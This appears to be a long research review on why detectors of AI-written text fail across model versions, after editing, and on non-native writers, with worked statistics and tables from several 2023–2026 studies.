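Accuracy did not decline steadily with each release, so a detector's age is a poor guide to whether it still works. A detector trained on Meta's earlier models caught 99.2 per cent of the rewrites by Llama 4 Maverick, but the rate fell to 3.8 per cent for Meta's next model. A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6 per cent of the rewrites by any version from GPT-5 onward. One trained only on Qwen 2.5 still caught 86 per cent of the rewrites by Qwen 3.8, which was released almost two years later.

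Detectors trained on newer models can also fail on older ones. Those trained on the three versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2 per cent of GPT-4's rewrites. This is a practical problem because not everyone whose writing a school or journal checks uses the newest model. In 47 of 104 pairs of versions from the same company, the detector trained on the earlier version caught fewer than half of the later version's rewrites. In 41 pairs, the detector trained on the later version caught fewer than half of the earlier version's rewrites.

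The breaks are unlikely to be a product of one detection method. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4 in both Hao's essays and these abstracts, although one detector used predictability and the other was a neural network. The breaks at GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer also persisted when Nakajima and Mizuno replaced their two-step procedure with a request to rewrite the paragraph "in an academic language" or to improve its clarity.

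### Why counting words fails too

The word-frequency detector in the table is the closest of these to a style statistic, and it did worse than the neural network at both breaks. It learns two numbers for each word: the share of sentences in AI rewrites that contain the word (p) and the share of sentences in human abstracts that contain it (q). A sentence then scores

sum of ln(p / q) for the words it contains + sum of ln((1 − p) / (1 − q)) for the words it lacks

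and the detector averages the scores of all the sentences in the abstract.

If "crucial" occurs in 6 per cent of the old version's sentences and 2 per cent of people's, the detector adds ln(0.06/0.02), or 1.10, to the score of a sentence with the word and subtracts 0.04 from the score of a sentence without it. If a new version no longer overuses "crucial", most of its sentences lose 0.04 for that word, and a little more for each of the other words the old version overused that they lack. The new version overuses different words, but the detector gives these little weight because it was trained on older text. The abstract therefore looks human because it lacks the words that the old version overused.

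A teacher who relies on a list of suspicious words can make the same mistake, because the words that suggest AI writing may change between model versions. The decline of "delve" and seven similar words in students' reports at Warwick in 2025 may be an early example of such a change.

Hao argues that detectors built on countable features tend to transfer better between models than neural networks, because the features reflect broad habits. The results for abstracts conflict with this, at least for individual words. Broader statistics such as nominalisations or sentence depth might last longer, but neither study tested them across the break at GPT-5. The nearest evidence is discouraging, since a classifier that combined 14 style statistics was only 78.6 per cent accurate on GPT-5.4-mini.

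### Measuring the distance between two versions

Nakajima and Mizuno looked for a way to predict which new versions would defeat an old detector. They compared the vocabularies of every pair of versions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which measures how far apart two distributions are. If P and Q are the shares that each word makes up in the two collections of text, and M is the average of P and Q, then

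JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where the sums run over all the words. The result is 0 if both versions use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common.

Suppose two model versions each use only two words. Version A uses "crucial" 80 per cent of the time and "central" 20 per cent, and version B does the opposite, so each word's average share is 50 per cent. The sum for version A is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28. The sum for version B is the same, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is the average of the two sums, is also 0.28. If version B used "crucial" 70 per cent of the time and "central" 30 per cent, the JSD would drop to about 0.01.

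For each of the 253 pairs formed by the 23 versions, the researchers compared the JSD between the two vocabularies with the share of one version's rewrites that a detector trained on the other caught, averaged over both directions. The rank correlation was −0.85, so detectors generally caught fewer rewrites when the vocabularies were further apart. The correlation was −0.92 for versions from the same company and −0.74 for versions from different companies. It was still −0.80 after the researchers adjusted for the time between releases, the company and the length of the rewrites. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two versions the detectors failed on, were also the two whose vocabulary was furthest from that of their nearest predecessor.

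The correlation does not prove that vocabulary causes the failures. A version that uses different words may also use different sentence structures, and the detector may be failing because of those. The cause matters less when the JSD is used as a warning signal, and computing it requires no human text. Whoever runs a detector can generate a sample with each new model and measure how much its vocabulary has changed.

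However, the comparison needs a large sample of text on the same topics from each version. In this study, every version rewrote the same 4,000 abstracts, so subject matter didn't affect the result. If one version wrote 30 essays on school uniforms and another wrote 30 on climate change, the JSD would mostly measure the difference in topic. A single teacher can't produce a reliable figure, but an examination board or a detector company could.

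### What retraining repairs

Retraining worked in Hao's study, where a single detector trained on essays by all seven models recognised each model's essays very well, including those by o4-mini and GPT-5. But the models all came from one company, and the training and test essays answered the same two questions.

Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways to cover all 23 versions. In one, they ran 23 detectors side by side, each with its own 1 per cent threshold, and flagged an abstract if any detector flagged it. In the other, they trained one pooled detector on rewrites by all the versions. They also sent 400 rewrites per version to Pangram, a commercial detector that some conferences and journals use.

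| Method | Human abstracts wrongly flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, each with its own threshold | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| 23 detectors, with one threshold for the whole set | 1.1% | 16.4% |
| One pooled detector | 0.8% | 33.8% |
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0.02% | 79.8% |

The false flags in the top row build up because each detector makes its own mistakes. If the mistakes were independent, 23 detectors that each flag 1 per cent of human texts would together flag 1 − 0.99²³, or 21 per cent. The real figure is lower because several detectors flag some of the same abstracts. With one detector the rate was 1.4 per cent, and it rose with each one the researchers added. A school that added a detector for every new chatbot would falsely accuse more students each year, even if their writing stayed the same.

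The second row shows that many of these false flags are avoidable. The researchers ranked each detector's score against its scores for human abstracts, took the highest of the 23 ranks, and set a single threshold on that. False flags fell to about 1 per cent, and the combined detectors still caught a median of 99.3 per cent of rewrites across the versions. The missed rewrites came mainly from Muse-Glimmer, where the detectors missed one in six.

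If Muse-Glimmer wrote 200 of 1,000 texts, separate thresholds would flag 197 of those 200 and 95 human texts, so about a third of the flagged texts would be human. The single threshold would flag 167 of the 200 and about 9 human texts, and the pooled detector would flag 132 and about 6.

A lack of training examples doesn't seem to explain the pooled detector's weakness. It learned from only 3,164 rewrites, about 140 per version, but when the researchers trained it on all the available rewrites, it still missed 37.9 per cent of Muse-Glimmer's, no better than before. The same kind of network caught 97.4 per cent when it was trained to detect Muse-Glimmer alone. The versions differ so much that a single boundary between "human" and "AI" apparently can't fit them all well.

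Pangram, a commercial detector, shows the same trade-off. It wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, but the share of rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5 per cent for GPT-5 to 79.8 per cent for Muse-Glimmer. That share was not significantly related to the model's release date. It also varied by subject, from 27 per cent in the social sciences to 45 per cent in the health sciences. Pangram retired this version on 30 September 2026.

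These numbers all come from rewritten abstracts, which keep the author's facts and many technical terms. An essay that a chatbot writes from scratch has more for a detector to find, so detectors might miss fewer AI-generated essays in a school. The rise in false flags does not depend on the kind of AI text, because false flags are human writing that detectors mistake for AI text.

### Habits that outlast a version

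Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, found that some habits in a model's style last, despite the breaks at GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer. They collected 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies, then gave each text to a recent language model and asked which model had written it, without providing a list of candidates or examples.

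Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 per cent of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Two of those models came out after Opus 5.5, and it still named the right company for 95 per cent of the texts by GPT-6.1 Sol and 99 per cent of those by Gemini 4 Argon. Google's models in the test date from March 2025 (Gemma 3) to October 2026 (Gemini 4 Argon), and Opus 5.5 recognised each as Google's at least 98 per cent of the time, so some habits pass from one version to the next.

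The exact version was much harder to identify. Opus 5.5 named it for 6 per cent of the texts, and for none of those written by the 24 models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company instead, as one would expect if a company's habits are more stable than those of any one version.

Opus 5.5 and the other judging models had to list the features behind each answer, and some are easy to count. They linked OpenAI's models with curly quotation marks and no comma before the "and" in a list, Anthropic's with spaces around dashes, and Google's with a mix of straight and curly quotation marks. Other features, such as "dry wit" in Claude's texts, cannot be counted. Punctuation is also unreliable evidence in a school, because a word processor can change quotation marks automatically and a student who retypes the text will replace them.

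These results are compatible with the failure of detectors at GPT-5. All four OpenAI models in this test date from March 2026 or later, so the test doesn't compare OpenAI models from before and after GPT-5. The judging models' training data also probably included writing by many generations of chatbots, while a detector trained on GPT-4 learned from that model alone. The texts were also much longer than ChatGPT's essays in the main study, with a median of about 870 words for news and 2,000 for stories.

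The 98 per cent is also less impressive than it sounds because the judging models named the big companies too often. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 recognised nearly every text by the three companies, but only 39 per cent of its "OpenAI" answers and 51 per cent of its "Anthropic" answers were right. It also gave one of those answers for most texts by xAI and MiniMax. "OpenAI" would be right more often in a school where nearly all AI essays came from ChatGPT, because there would be few texts by smaller companies to mislabel.

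A company's style can also disappear between two versions. Fable 5.2 attributed 93 per cent of the texts by Kimi K2.5 to its Chinese maker, Moonshot, and 77 per cent of those by its successor, K2.6. It attributed none of Kimi K3's texts to Moonshot and nearly all of them to Claude. Desai and colleagues suggest distillation (training one model on another's output) as the cause, and note that Anthropic has reported Moonshot for doing this with Claude. A separate analysis of style statistics found the same shift, so it is not just a quirk of the judging models.

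The benchmark built on Biber's dimensions found no such company styles. Models from one company usually did not group together, and Claude models were scattered among GPT and Gemini models. The results probably differ because the tasks did. The benchmark had each model continue another writer's text in the same style, which hides the model's own habits, while Desai and colleagues let the models write in their default style. The benchmark's six broad dimensions would also miss a habit as specific as putting spaces around dashes.

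Desai and colleagues also used language models to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text, which might avoid retraining a detector for every release. On a collection of 36,427 documents that included student essays, Opus 5.5 recognised 98.6 per cent of the texts written entirely by AI. It wrongly flagged about 0.1 per cent of the English texts that the researchers trusted were written by people.

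To check whether the models had simply memorised public data, the study tested Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 200 stories from after their training. Their accuracy at identifying who wrote the prose fell by less than 2 percentage points. But the same two models had written the AI stories in that set, so the result is weak evidence about future versions.

A test on 1,000 news articles from November 2026 is closer to what a teacher faces, because any model could have written them. Opus 5.5 flagged only 77 per cent of the articles that a newer version of Pangram labelled as AI. The researchers suggest that models newer than the judges may have written some of them. Pangram may also have mislabelled some, and because the true authorship is unknown, it is unclear how much of the drop is due to new versions.

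## Prompts, editing and mixed authorship

The model version only partly determines how an essay turns out. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, gave GPT-5-mini the same 1,375 student essays with different requests. The results averaged 2,865 characters when they asked it simply to improve the essay, and 5,111 when they asked for a stronger argument, counterarguments and better logical links. Neither request mentioned length, so a prompt can raise raw counts, such as modal verbs per essay, by making the text longer even when it doesn't ask for that.

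Stating a length in the prompt does not solve this. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) found in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* that models polishing a text tend to treat a word limit as a target. ChatGPT also wrote more than Herbold's team requested. Even so, most of the studies in Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey used a single prompt.

### Register and role

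A register is the variety of language that suits a situation, such as a news report or a chat between friends. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven open models adapt to registers as people do. Each model wrote 600 texts in each of five registers: conversation, introductions to research papers, how-to articles, short stories and BBC news. A program then counted Biber's 67 features in the texts, all cut to about 400 tokens.

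To compare a model's texts with people's, the researchers used the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²):

MMD² = (average similarity of two human texts) + (average similarity of two model texts) − 2 × (average similarity of a human text and a model text)

Similarity is 1 for texts with identical counts and approaches 0 as the counts diverge. Suppose similarity averages 0.60 between pairs of human texts, 0.75 between pairs of model texts, and 0.55 between a human text and a model text. Then MMD² is 0.60 + 0.75 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.25. A model whose average counts match the human average still scores above 0 if its texts vary less than human texts do.

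Two samples of human texts rarely differed by more than about 0.0025. Every model differed from human texts by more than that in every register, and the gaps were much wider in conversation than in how-to articles. Qwen models came closest to human texts in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus 70B came closest in research papers and how-to articles.

The researchers then put up to three human texts in the right register into the prompt. This usually made the model's writing a little more like people's, and occasionally much more, but no model reached a human-like distribution. The comparison covered hundreds of texts at a time, so the remaining gap may not be visible in a single essay.

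In the main study, all the models used more nominalisations than people did in all five registers, except for the Qwen models in short stories. The study included no student essays, but a difference that appears in both stories and research papers is less likely to depend on one prompt.

The role that a prompt assigns also matters, as when Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitated weak pupils in *SWIM*. Even the wording of a role has an effect. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), models gave personal advice in the role of a native speaker, and only the clause describing the speaker varied. The main differences in language kept their direction, but their size and statistical significance changed.

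### Temperature

A chatbot usually draws each word at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If word i has probability pᵢ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose three candidates for the next word have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.3 these become 0.91, 0.09 and 0.002, so the model nearly always picks the first, and at a temperature of 0 it always does.

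*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* tests text that Llama 3.1 8B generated from the same 1,000 prompts at three temperatures. A classifier combining 14 style statistics distinguished this text from human writing with 82.2 per cent accuracy at a temperature of 0.3, 80.7 per cent at 0.7 and 79.5 per cent at 1.0. Lexical diversity was the most useful statistic at every temperature. The drop of 2.7 points is small compared with the gap of almost 20 points between the easiest and hardest models to detect among the eight in the main experiment, but the paper tests temperature on only one small model.

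Other measurements also suggest temperature has a limited effect. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* reports that MATTR was at least as high at temperature 1 as at 0 for every model except DeepSeek in Czech. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* found no systematic effect on Biber's dimensions. Temperature therefore mainly affects vocabulary, so the falling accuracy is slightly surprising, because a more varied vocabulary should make AI text easier to recognise. Llama's text may have become more human-like in other respects, or part of the drop may be chance.

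### What editing does to the counts

Many students write a draft themselves and then ask a chatbot to work on it. *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026) reports that six of eight participants with unlimited access to a model began their essay on their own and prompted the model later. Eight people are too few for a reliable percentage, but an essay written this way can easily mix the student's writing with the model's.

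The largest experiment on such texts is in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*. The researchers had three open models edit 1,000 of their human texts. They used 31 requests, from fixing the grammar to adding detail, each at three intended degrees of change. After they set aside 20 originals for training classifiers, 273,420 edited texts remained.

The edit ratio measures how much a text actually changed. It is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the number of words in the longer text. Turning "School uniforms reduce bullying" into "School uniforms can reduce peer bullying" takes two insertions, and the longer version has six words, so the ratio is 0.33. Most of the editing was heavy rewriting, since the ratio was 0.6 or higher in 53 per cent of the edited texts and 0.2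 or lower in only 2 per cent.

The edited texts had slightly higher lexical diversity (d = 0.24) and lower word-frequency entropy (d = −0.28) than their originals. Text that a model writes from scratch tends to score higher than human text on both measures. The largest reported effect was a steep drop (d = −3.10) in lexical density, the share of words that carry content rather than grammatical function.

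These values of d are not comparable with those in the main study because the researchers divided the average change by the standard deviation of the changes rather than that of the texts. If the two sets of texts have the same standard deviation and a correlation of r, the ordinary d equals the paired d times √(2(1 − r)). With r = 0.9, a paired d of −3.10 would shrink to about −1.4.

The −3.10 is also doubtful because it conflicts with the article's results by type of request. Lexical density hardly changes for grammar corrections (d = −0.01) and rises for the other seven types (d = 0.17 to 0.45), so it cannot have fallen steeply overall. A rise fits other evidence better. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, models that revised student essays added nouns and adjectives and removed pronouns and determiners such as "the", which should raise the share of content words.

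The breakdown is more useful to a teacher than the overall averages, because different requests move the same statistic in opposite directions:

| Request | Lexical diversity | Entropy | Text length | Sentence length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix spelling, grammar or punctuation | −0.30 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.14 |
| Make it clearer | 0.66 | −0.17 | −0.47 | −0.01 |
| Make it more concise | 0.80 | −0.61 | −0.70 | −0.33 |
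| Add detail | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

Correcting the grammar barely changed most of the statistics. Lexical diversity fell, possibly because misspelt words had counted as extra types. It rose after a request for concision, partly because it is measured here as the plain type-token ratio, which tends to be higher in shorter texts.

The classifier based on the 14 style statistics separated edited text from generated text (AUC 0.98) better than from human text (AUC 0.80). At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, it detected only 34 per cent of the edited texts. EditLens, a neural detector that estimates how much AI has changed a text, was better at separating edited text from human text. Its larger version had an AUC of 0.97 for edited against human text and 0.85 for edited against generated text.

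The frequency of single words changed more than the broad statistics. "Notably" was 27 times as frequent in the edited texts as in human ones, "consequently" 21 times and "additionally" 6 times, while "it is important to" became much rarer. A student who asked only for smoother sentences could therefore end up with several words on a teacher's list of suspicious words.

### When a model revises a student's essay

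Even light edits by a language model can substantially change the style of a student essay. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* uses 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021 and then revised after expert feedback. The researchers gave the first drafts and the feedback to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students' own revisions typically changed the share of any word class by less than 5 per cent. When asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 per cent.

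Even a request for grammar corrections could change what a student claimed. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars", and Claude Haiku removed the "perhaps" and added a condition. Edits like this remove hedges and opinion markers, which are more common in students' essays than in GPT-4's. The models were also given the expert's feedback, so they may have changed more than they would have for a student who asked only for punctuation corrections.

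Inoshita and colleagues found that students' essays became more alike in cohesion, meaning how well an essay's parts connect, after GPT-5-mini revised them. GPT-5 scored each essay from 1 to 5 on cohesion and other features. The standard deviation of the cohesion scores fell from 0.47 for the originals to between 0.22 and 0.26 for the revisions, cutting the variance by 68 to 78 per cent. When the prompt simply asked GPT-5-mini to improve the essay, scores for the least cohesive third rose from 2.09 to 4.07, and scores for the most cohesive third rose from 3.49 to 4.12.

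Not every feature converged. The standard deviation for depth of argument fell from 0.27 to 0.20 with the simple request, but rose to 0.37 with the request about the argument's structure. The judge and the editor also came from the same company, which weakens the scores. If GPT-5 gives a 4 to almost any tidy essay, the essays will look more alike than they are.

By these scores, the revised essays were closer to essays that GPT-5-mini wrote alone than to the students' originals. With the 14 style statistics, however, edited texts were harder to tell from human text than from generated text. The results may conflict because the two studies measured different things. Weak student essays also leave an editor more to change than Wikipedia articles do. Neither team took both measurements on the same essays.

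### Eight levels of contribution

Gehring and Paaßen (2025), in *Assessing LLM Text Detection in Educational Contexts*, built the GEDE (Generative Essay Detection in Education) collection of student essays to test detectors on essays written with partial AI help. It has 916 human essays, of which 402 come from Essay Forum (also the source of the main study's student essays), 75 are by American pupils and 439 are by students at British universities. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B produced most of the more than 12,500 AI versions, which cover seven levels of student contribution. The untouched human essays are the eighth level.

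None of the detectors relies on style statistics alone. DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT check whether a language model assigns the text a higher probability than slightly altered versions of it. Ghostbuster combines word probabilities from several weaker models. The RoBERTa network was trained on untouched and fully generated essays. The table gives each detector's AUC at each level.

| Level | What the model did | DetectGPT | Fast-DetectGPT | Ghostbuster | RoBERTa |
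|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve-Human | Corrected minor language mistakes | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Rewrite-Human | Rewrote the student's essay | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Summary | Wrote from a summary of the student's essay | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Task+Summary | Wrote from the summary and the question | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Task | Wrote from the question alone | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
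| Rewrite-LLM | Rewrote a generated essay | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Humanize | Paraphrased a generated essay to disguise it | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The AUC measures how well the detector separates Improve-Human and Rewrite-Human essays from essays written from the question alone, and essays at the other levels from untouched student essays. A fifth detector, Intrinsic-Dim, was close to chance at most levels.

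Essays that a model wrote from a summary of the student's ideas were as easy to detect as essays written with no input from the student. However, another program produced the summaries, and real students' notes might lead to different essays.

Detector performance depends heavily on what the teacher permits. When only untouched essays counted as acceptable, the four detectors had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.94 on the whole collection. The range fell to 0.77 to 0.89 when corrected essays also counted as acceptable, and to 0.63 to 0.78 when the rule also allowed rewriting and essays written from a summary. If the scores follow bell curves, a detector with an AUC of 0.89 would catch somewhat more than half of the forbidden essays at a 5 per cent false positive rate. Gehring and Paaßen conclude that current detectors are unsuitable for schools.

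### Grammar help allowed, generation forbidden

A teacher who allows AI editing but not generation has to separate edited essays from generated ones. The 14 style statistics had an AUC of 0.98 on that comparison, but when the same researchers had a classifier sort texts into human, edited and generated, it labelled 6.4 per cent of the human texts, 5.5 per cent of the edited ones and 89.2 per cent of the generated ones as generated. Suppose 1,000 students hand in 400 unaided, 500 edited and 100 generated essays. The classifier would flag about 26 students who had no help, 28 who had permitted help and 89 who broke the rule. More than a third of the flagged students would have followed the rule, even assuming the classifier works as well on essays as on the abstracts, articles and stories it was trained on.

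Scientific conferences have the same problem with peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess each other's papers. Some let reviewers polish their reviews with a chatbot but not generate them. Saha and colleagues tested whether such a rule is enforceable, using reviews from 2017 or earlier that several models had polished for grammar, flow and clarity. Two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, labelled 3.1 and 3.4 per cent of the polished reviews as "AI", even though both also have a "Mixed" label. They detected 98.3 and 95.8 per cent of fully generated reviews.

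In the imaginary school, about 18 per cent of GPTZero's accusations would be false, given its rates, which include a 1 per cent error rate on unaided reviews. For Pangram, which flagged none of the unaided reviews, the figure would be about 14 per cent. The student's choice of chatbot would also matter, since Pangram flagged 0.5 per cent of the reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.3 per cent of those polished by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Corrections in the style of the grammar checker Grammarly were the only kind of help that did not cause a notable number of false flags, so a rule that permits only such corrections is safer for students than one that permits "polishing".

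Older results were far worse. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) reports that after "extremely minor" edits by Llama 2 7B, Pangram flagged 43 per cent of the texts and GPTZero 65 per cent. *Style as a Confound* (2026) found that professional human editing also changes how detectors classify academic papers written by people.

A student can also break the rule by accident. Saha and colleagues found that models sometimes add new content when asked only to improve the language, especially if the request does not tell them to keep the content as it is. When the request lacked that instruction, Pangram labelled about 20 per cent of the polished reviews "AI".

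If the student has kept the first draft, the teacher can compare it with the final essay. The edit ratio measures how much of the wording changed, and reading both versions shows whether the argument also changed. A high ratio alone does not prove that the student used AI, because students also rewrite their own work.

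## Which students' own essays look machine-written

The human averages in the main study come from 90 learners of English, who posted their essays on a forum where native speakers commented on them. Every style statistic compares an essay with those of the writers the researchers chose, so a cut-off that flags 1 per cent of these students may flag many more in another group.

Take nominalisations. The forum students averaged 1.06 per sentence (standard deviation 0.51) and GPT-4 averaged 1.73. If the values follow a bell curve, 1 per cent of the forum students lie above 2.25. For a class whose average is δ standard deviations higher than theirs, the share of honest students above that cut-off is

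false positive rate = Φ(δ − 2.33)

where Φ is again the share of a bell curve below a given point. A class that averages 1.32 (δ = 0.5) has a false positive rate of 3.4 per cent. One that averages 1.57 (δ = 1), which is about GPT-3.5's level, has a rate of 9 per cent. The cut-off catches only about one in seven of GPT-4's essays, so in the second class it would flag a GPT-4 essay only 1.6 times as often as an honest one.

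For some groups of students, some rules get the difference between student and chatbot writing backwards. Liu and Liu's American students wrote much longer sentences than GPT-4o mini, so a rule that treats an average above 20 words per sentence as a sign of ChatGPT would flag the argument sections of about nine in ten of them. A reference group also becomes outdated as students pick up chatbots' vocabulary.

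### The TOEFL essays

Detectors that use word probabilities depend on a reference group too. The dispute about their fairness began with Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They collected 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum, written by non-native speakers in 2020 or earlier, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13 or 14 years old. In March 2023 they ran both sets through seven public detectors: Originality.AI, Quill.org, Sapling, Crossplag, GPTZero, ZeroGPT and OpenAI's own tool. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2 per cent of the TOEFL essays and 5.2 per cent of the American ones.

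All seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on at most about three essays (0.612⁷, or 3 per cent), so something in the 18 essays misled all the detectors. Liang and colleagues found that these essays had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, which they attribute to limited vocabulary. A learner who knows "hard" but not "gruelling" writes the common word, which a language model predicts more easily.

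Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the detectors then flagged 11.8 per cent of them. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the rate rose from 5.2 to 56.7 per cent. They call these flags misclassifications, but ChatGPT had helped to write both rewritten sets. The test is still informative because the detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after a chatbot had worked on them. The detectors were responding to predictable wording, regardless of whether a student or a chatbot had chosen it.

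A writer can use only common words and still rarely repeat them, so limited vocabulary in this sense differs from low lexical diversity. Kendro's finding that native and non-native writers have equally diverse vocabulary therefore doesn't contradict Liang's result. A detector that relied on diversity might even have the opposite bias and flag the writers with the most varied vocabulary, since recent models score higher on diversity than most people.

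Liang and colleagues concede that their samples are small, but a gap of 56 percentage points is too wide to be chance. A bigger problem is that the two groups of essays differ in the writers' age and country and in the task, as well as in native language. Turnitin, which sells a detector that was not among the seven tested, also objects that all the TOEFL essays were under 150 words. A second comparison by Liang and colleagues avoids some of these problems. It covers 1,574 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell two months before ChatGPT's release. Authors based in non-English-speaking countries wrote abstracts with lower perplexity (p = 0.035), and the difference remained after adjusting for the reviewers' ratings.

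*Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) argues that the evidence was still too thin to establish a bias, although the use of perplexity made one plausible. As an extreme case of the same weakness, it reports that several detectors flagged the Constitution of the United States, which appears so often in language models' training data that they can predict it almost word for word.

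### Detectors trained on test takers

The main reply came from ETS in a 2024 article in *Computers & Education* by Jiang, Hao, Fauss and Li. According to Zu and colleagues, the researchers trained detectors on 10,000 ChatGPT essays and 10,000 by real test takers, written in response to 50 GRE questions. In a video about the work, Jiang says the accuracy was close to 100 per cent. The researchers found no evidence that the detectors were biased against non-native speakers.

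| | Liang and colleagues | Jiang, Hao, Fauss and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors | Seven public tools, most of them built on GPT-2 | Classifiers built for the test, using e-rater's features and GPT-2 perplexity |
| Training data | Chosen by the tools' makers | Essays from the same test |
| Human essays | 179 | 10,000 |
| Result | 61 per cent of learners' essays flagged, 5 per cent of the Americans' | No evidence of bias |

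The training data probably matter most to whether a detector is fair. Fair and unfair detectors both used perplexity, so perplexity alone does not make a detector unfair. A classifier trained on thousands of predictable essays labelled "human" learns that predictability is weak evidence of machine writing and gives more weight to other features. It would not learn this if its human examples came mostly from fluent writers.

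Zu's own study supports this explanation. Its writers had ten minutes to write at least 100 words for an English test, so their essays were about as short as Liang's. The feature-based detector wrongly flagged only 4.1 per cent of them, and the neural network 0.9 per cent. Averaging the outputs of two detectors, one trained on GPT-3.5 and one on GPT-4, cut these rates to 1.4 and 0.1 per cent, but the feature-based version then missed 178 of 2,000 AI essays instead of 55. Zu and colleagues did not compare native with non-native writers, but detectors can evidently judge learners' short essays with false positive rates far below 61 per cent.

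The reply shows that a detector can be fair to non-native writers, but it doesn't refute Liang's finding about the seven public tools. GRE candidates are applying to graduate school, so the non-native speakers among them probably write better English than many learners in schools. Few teachers have thousands of learners' essays on the question they have just set. Hao, who co-wrote the reply, uses it to argue that detectors shouldn't be banned, just as we regulate cars rather than ban them because of accidents. But car buyers can look up crash tests, while the makers of commercial detectors generally don't publish how they trained them.

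### Sixteen detectors on American school essays

*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger, later test of 16 detectors on 41,743 persuasive essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, 10,664 of them English-language learners. Most of the detectors were more likely to flag the learners, but usually only slightly. The average scores of learners and other pupils differed by 0.14 to 0.18 for three detectors and by less than 0.05 for the other 13.

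Two of those three detectors, ZipPy and a version of DeTeCtive, did worse than chance on a separate test with AI essays (AUCs of 0.26 and 0.48). Desklib, the most accurate of the 16 (AUC 0.99), had a gap of only 0.001. Across all 16, the better a detector was at recognising AI essays, the less its errors tended to depend on who had written the essay (r = −0.49), although 16 detectors is a small sample for a correlation.

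Stowe and colleagues also fitted a regression to each detector's errors, controlling for perplexity and essay length. If detectors flag learners because their writing has low perplexity, as Liang believes, controlling for perplexity removes much of the effect the researchers were looking for. The regression is better evidence that something other than perplexity also leads some detectors to flag learners.

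Seven detectors flagged non-White learners significantly more often than other pupils, while only one did so for White learners. This difference is partly due to sample size. There were 9,443 essays by non-White learners and 1,221 by White learners, so a gap for White learners has to be almost three times as wide to count as significant.

*Who Writes What* (2025) reports that a writer's level of English affected the results of all ten detectors in one comparison, but the ranking of the levels differed between detectors. So a school cannot assume that the weakest writers are always the ones at risk.

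Companies that sell detectors report better results. Turnitin tested up to 2,000 texts per group and found no significant difference in false positive rates between native speakers and learners for texts of at least 300 words. The rates were slightly above its 1 per cent target. The gap was wider for shorter texts. With groups of that size, the test could miss a true difference of about 0.7 percentage points, which at a rate near 1.5 per cent would mean roughly 50 per cent more false accusations against one group.

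GPTZero reports that version 5.0 of its detector flagged none of 10,402 American school essays, 914 of them by English learners. The usual rule of thumb, three divided by the number of essays, suggests that the true rate of false flags for these learners is probably below about 0.33 per cent. This is a great improvement if the detector still catches AI essays at the same setting, since a detector that labelled every text human would also make no false accusations.

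### The same manuscripts before and after editing

Comparing groups of people always mixes differences in language with differences in topic, age and task. *Style as a Confound* avoids this by comparing 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers with versions of the same manuscripts that professional native-speaker editors had corrected. One of its three authors works for the editing company. The table shows the share of manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 that each of five of the 13 detectors wrongly flagged as machine-written.

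| Detector | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

After the same corrections, Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ rated the essays as more likely to be machine-written, and MAGE rated them as less likely. Elsewhere the article gives somewhat different sizes for these changes, but the same directions. The corrections changed the usual style statistics only modestly, shortening sentences by 0.8 words on average and raising the type-token ratio by 0.005.

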